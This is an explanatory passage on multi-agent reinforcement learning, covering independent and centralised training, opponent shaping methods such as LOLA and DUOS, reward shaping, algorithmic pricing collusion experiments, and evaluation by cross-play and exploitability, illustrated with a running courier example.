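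Garrido-Merchán advises designers to answer these questions for the conditions in which the agents will work, not for the simulator. If a dispatcher will assign both routes every morning, the two couriers are in effect one agent with four actions, and any ordinary method will work. With ten couriers, that agent would have 1,024 actions, and the number of actions would become the difficulty. Ordinary methods also work if the other agents never learn. The problem is harder when agents must decide for themselves while others are also learning.

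### Learning independently

Independent learners lose the usual guarantees when other agents are also learning, but ordinary methods such as PPO often work well for them when the agents share a reward. In 2020, Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested independent PPO on a standard set of cooperative battles in the video game StarCraft II and found that it did as well as or better than leading methods that learn a joint value.

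When agents share a reward, any change that raises one agent's return raises everyone's. The shared return therefore plays the same role as Φ did for the two couriers, and agents that improve it one at a time can't cycle. Garrido-Merchán lists a proof that independent policy gradients reach an equilibrium in Markov games with this property. Limiting the size of updates, as PPO does, probably helps too, because the other agents' policies then change little from one update to the next.

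The equilibrium may still be poor. Suppose two couriers can each steer a piano left or right round a pillar, or leave it and carry boxes. They earn 10 if they steer the same way, lose 100 if they steer opposite ways and drop it, earn 2 if both carry boxes, and earn nothing if only one does. While both still choose at random, steering left earns an average of (10 − 100 + 0)/3 = −30, and so does steering right. Carrying boxes earns an average of 0.67, so both couriers learn to do that and earn 2 instead of 10. A lenient learner can avoid this by ignoring some bad results early in training, when a partner's random choices often cause them, but it may also ignore real dangers.

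### A critic that sees every action

A firm that trains all the agents can use an actor-critic method in which the critic receives every agent's observations and actions, while each actor receives only its own observations. The critic is needed only during training, so afterward each actor can choose actions without it or the other agents' observations. MADDPG, a widely used method from 2017, works this way.

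If the other courier takes A half the time, an ordinary critic predicts 30 minutes for a trip by A, which becomes wrong as soon as the other courier's habits change. A critic that receives the other courier's choice as input predicts either 20 or 40 minutes, and these predictions stay correct whatever the other courier learns. This helps less on longer tasks, because the value of an action also depends on what everyone does next. Garrido-Merchán classes the method as a heuristic with no guarantee of convergence, and it doesn't steer the agents towards the best equilibrium.

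Value factorisation is a related approach in which each agent learns its own action values and a network combines them into a value for the team. The usual version requires that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's, so the team gets the best combination when each agent picks its own best action. The couriers' route game doesn't fit this form, because A is the better choice only when the other courier takes B. If the shared reward is minus the total time and the couriers try all four combinations equally often, the closest fit assigns −53.3 to every combination except A and A. Route B then looks best to both couriers, and their total time is 60 minutes instead of 50. More data wouldn't help, because the network can't represent the true team values.

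### Self-play with averaging or regularisation

When agents have opposing interests, a designer can train one against a copy of itself, a method called self-play. In plain self-play, the policies tend to circle the equilibrium, so the designer needs to either average them over training or change the training method so that they converge.

Counterfactual regret minimisation, a method developed for games such as poker, records at every decision how much more each action would have earned so far than the agent did. It then chooses actions in proportion to these regrets, ignoring negative ones. As with multiplicative weights, the average of its policies over training approaches equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. When a neural network stores the regrets, the network's errors limit how close the average can get.

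Regularisation instead penalises each agent for straying from a reference policy, which makes the current policies settle. The designer then moves the reference to where they settled and repeats the process. The last policy is then good enough to use without averaging. Both guarantees require two players with exactly opposed interests, so neither covers the two self-employed couriers.

### Training against a varied population

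An agent that has met only its own copy may do badly against anyone else. Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, builds up a collection of opponents:

1. Play every policy in the collection against every other and record the results in a table.
2. Compute a mixture of these policies, such as an equilibrium of the table.
3. Train a new policy to beat that mixture, and add it to the collection.

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted this idea to matching pennies. In each of six rounds, they trained an opponent to exploit their learning agent, then trained the agent against a mixture of opponents that included the exploiters. The amount an opponent could gain against the agent fell from 0.376 to 0.144.

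Training against varied opponents can also produce cooperation. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns a player more reward in the current round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents with memory on games of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple policies with random settings, without being told which kind it faced. These agents learnt to cooperate. Agents learnt to defect when they trained only against each other or were told who they were facing.

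The researchers traced how the cooperation arose. An agent trained against varied opponents learnt to identify its opponent and adapt during the game. This adaptability made it exploitable, and a new agent trained against a frozen copy of it learnt to extort it, cooperating just enough to keep it cooperating. When two such extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. However, the simple policies remember only one round, so the experiment doesn't show how these agents would treat more sophisticated, unfamiliar opponents.

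### Shaping how others learn

Opponent shaping makes deliberate use of the other agent's learning. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the method known as LOLA. An ordinary learner improves its return against the opponent's present policy. A LOLA agent improves the return it expects after the opponent has made one more learning step. If agent 1 has weights θ₁ and return V₁, its update is

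θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where δ is its own step size, η is the opponent's, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients with respect to each agent's weights. The first gradient term is ordinary learning. In the last term, ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 would gain from a change in the opponent's weights, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's weights alter the direction in which the opponent learns.

In the earlier game with rewards xy and −xy, these two factors are x and −1. With both step sizes at 0.1, LOLA therefore subtracts 0.01x from the first agent's usual step. The squared distance from the equilibrium grows by 1% per step under ordinary learning, but shrinks by about 1% per step if both agents use LOLA. If only one does, they circle the equilibrium at a roughly constant distance.

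In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary learners usually ended up defecting. Two LOLA agents learnt tit-for-tat, each copying the other's previous move. Each agent also gained by switching from ordinary learning to LOLA.

LOLA has to know the opponent's rewards and learning rule, and has to know or estimate its weights. It also assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner, which is wrong when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. It corrects this inconsistency. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* reports that LOLA often fails to learn reciprocity when the policies are neural networks, partly because two sets of weights that produce the same behaviour can lead to different updates.

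Advantage Alignment, a 2025 method, adds a term to an ordinary policy-gradient method such as PPO, as *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) explains. The term favours actions that help another agent after things have gone well for the learner, and actions that hurt the other agent after things have gone badly for the learner. The method avoids differentiating through the opponent's update and works with more than two agents.

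Other successors learn to shape by trial and error over many of the opponent's updates. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, did this with two copies of a 2-billion-weight language model. The opponent updated its weights after every 20-round game. The shaper updated only after five games, using its total reward, so it could learn which moves led the opponent to form habits that benefited the shaper. Two ordinary learners defected and earned 1 each per round. Against a shaper, the ordinary learner earned 0.10 and the shaper 3.96. In a stag hunt, where the players' interests are more closely aligned, a shaper raised both players' rewards from 1.30 to 3.96. These were small games with two actions, but they show that an agent that keeps learning from its encounters can learn to let itself be exploited.

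The newest method, Lee and colleagues' DUOS, needs no information about the opponent beyond its moves. During training it discovers a learning rule, which then updates the agent's policy from its own experience. After 50 matches of the iterated prisoner's dilemma against DUOS, an ordinary learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16.4%. When the researchers replayed the matches with DUOS using its final policy from the start, the ordinary learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds, so the way DUOS changed its policy must have taught the opponent to cooperate. Two copies of DUOS almost always cooperated with each other. In Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, DUOS and older shapers mostly crashed because neither would give way. In a larger grid game, the discovered rule amounted to ordinary REINFORCE and did no shaping.

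Agents could avoid guessing what others will do by reading each other's policies. In work by Lin and colleagues, language models write policies as code, so each model can read its opponent's program and revise its own in response. In theory, this allows cooperation even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because a program can check that its opponent will cooperate before cooperating itself. The researchers tested the method on simple coordination games and a cooperative foraging task.

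### When a shaped reward changes the game

A designer who controls the rewards can avoid some of these difficulties. Potential-based bonuses are still harmless with several agents, as long as each agent's potential depends only on its own information. Garrido-Merchán warns that a bonus that depends on other agents' actions has no such guarantee and generally creates a different game, though the designer may intend this.

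Suppose a city charges each self-employed courier for the delay they cause the other. When both take A, each adds 20 minutes to the other's trip, so each is charged for 20 minutes on top of the 40 their own trip takes. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each courier now takes A a quarter of the time instead of half, and their average combined travel time falls from 60 minutes to 57.5.

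If two couriers share a reward of minus their total time, penalizing each one instead for its own time plus the delay it causes the other doesn't change the equilibria. This penalty equals the total time minus the time the other courier would have taken alone, which the penalized courier can't affect. The resulting reward is called a difference reward. It makes learning easier because each agent's reward reflects its own contribution and varies less with what its teammates do.

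### What pricing experiments show

Pricing is the best-studied case of mixed interests. Two sellers compete for customers, but both earn more if both keep their prices high. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated two sellers that used Q-learning to choose among 15 prices, based only on the prices from the previous round. Their prices settled well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a round, the other cut its price too, and then both raised their prices again. The researchers concluded that the sellers had learnt to punish undercutting, as members of a cartel do.

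*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers. Prices averaged 0.67 on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. A forced one-round price cut was unprofitable for 92% of pairs, as in the original.

They then froze the sellers' policies to test the explanation. Forcing a seller to raise its price started the same price war as forcing it to cut, so the response wasn't specific to cheating. When the partner was programmed to keep its price high until undercut and then punish forever, 77% of sellers undercut it within four rounds. The best possible plan against each frozen partner would have raised a seller's profit by an average of 17.5%, but the sellers had stopped exploring before they found such plans. In five pairs trained until their policies stopped changing, the best plan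 would still have raised profit by 10.4%.

This supports the objection that the high prices come from poor learning. In a related comparison in *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), sellers that learnt what every price would have earned reached competitive prices, while sellers that learnt only from the price they had charged did not. Q-learning is also slow, and *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes it as impractical for learning in a live market.

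Better learning algorithms do not reliably prevent collusion. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), more advanced algorithms reached collusive prices much faster than Q-learning did, and in some runs neither seller could gain by changing its policy. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that very simple software can also raise prices. The software estimates how demand depends on price and sets the price that looks best, without any threat of retaliation.

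Market data are also concerning. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), in German petrol markets with two stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. These data can't show whether the software punishes undercutting, because they don't include its responses to prices that no station charged. Although the case that the algorithms in Calvano's experiment learned to form a cartel now looks weak, customers pay the higher prices whatever causes them.

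### Testing agents with strangers

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired frozen sellers from separate training runs. The price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, even though every seller had trained in the same way. The high prices had depended on each seller facing the partner it trained with. In general, return against training partners measures how well the agents fit each other, and it may be a poor measure of how good either one is.

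Pairing agents from separate runs in this way is called cross-play. Suppose a firm trains two pairs of couriers. In run 1 the first courier learns to take A and the second B, and in run 2 they learn the reverse. Mixing the pairs gives these total times:

| | Second courier from run 1 (takes B) | Second courier from run 2 (takes A) |
|---|---|---|
| First courier from run 1 (takes A) | 50 minutes | 80 minutes |
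| First courier from run 2 (takes B) | 60 minutes | 50 minutes |

Both runs look perfect at 50 minutes, but the mixed pairs average 70. Nothing in either run's training scores would have warned the firm.

A team's return may not show that its convention has broken. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) used MADDPG to train a speaker to tell a listener which coloured landmark to approach, then changed the colours halfway through training. The average return hardly moved, and a statistical test on the raw returns detected the change in only one of three runs. Their own detector, which looks for bursts of variation in smoothed returns, detected it in all three after about 260 episodes, but it also raised roughly eight false alarms per run before the change.

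When interests are opposed, the appropriate measure is exploitability, or how much an opponent could gain by training to beat the agent. Suppose the courier takes road A on 70% of mornings and trains against a robber who waits on each road half the time. The winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1, so the courier averages 0, the most any courier can guarantee. But a robber who always waited on A would win 70% of the time, and the courier would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The courier's exploitability is therefore 0.4, while a courier who chooses by coin toss has an exploitability of 0. In large games, designers estimate exploitability by freezing the agent and training an opponent against it, but this can miss weaknesses that a better opponent would find.

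When agents have mixed interests, a designer can compute NashConv, the sum of what each agent could gain by changing only its own policy. If both self-employed couriers take B, each could save 10 minutes by moving to A, so NashConv is 20 minutes. A value of zero means the agents are in equilibrium.

An agent that will meet strangers also needs testing with kinds of partners it never trained with, such as agents built by other methods, scripted policies and people. The designer has to decide what counts as success, because different scores can rank the same agent very differently. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, DUOS had the highest average reward in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, although it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. In the stag hunt, it earned more than its opponent in every pairing but ranked only fifth by average reward. A hunter in that game can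 earn more than its partner only by catching a hare, worth 3, while the partner waits for the stag and gets nothing, but both would earn 4 if they hunted the stag together.
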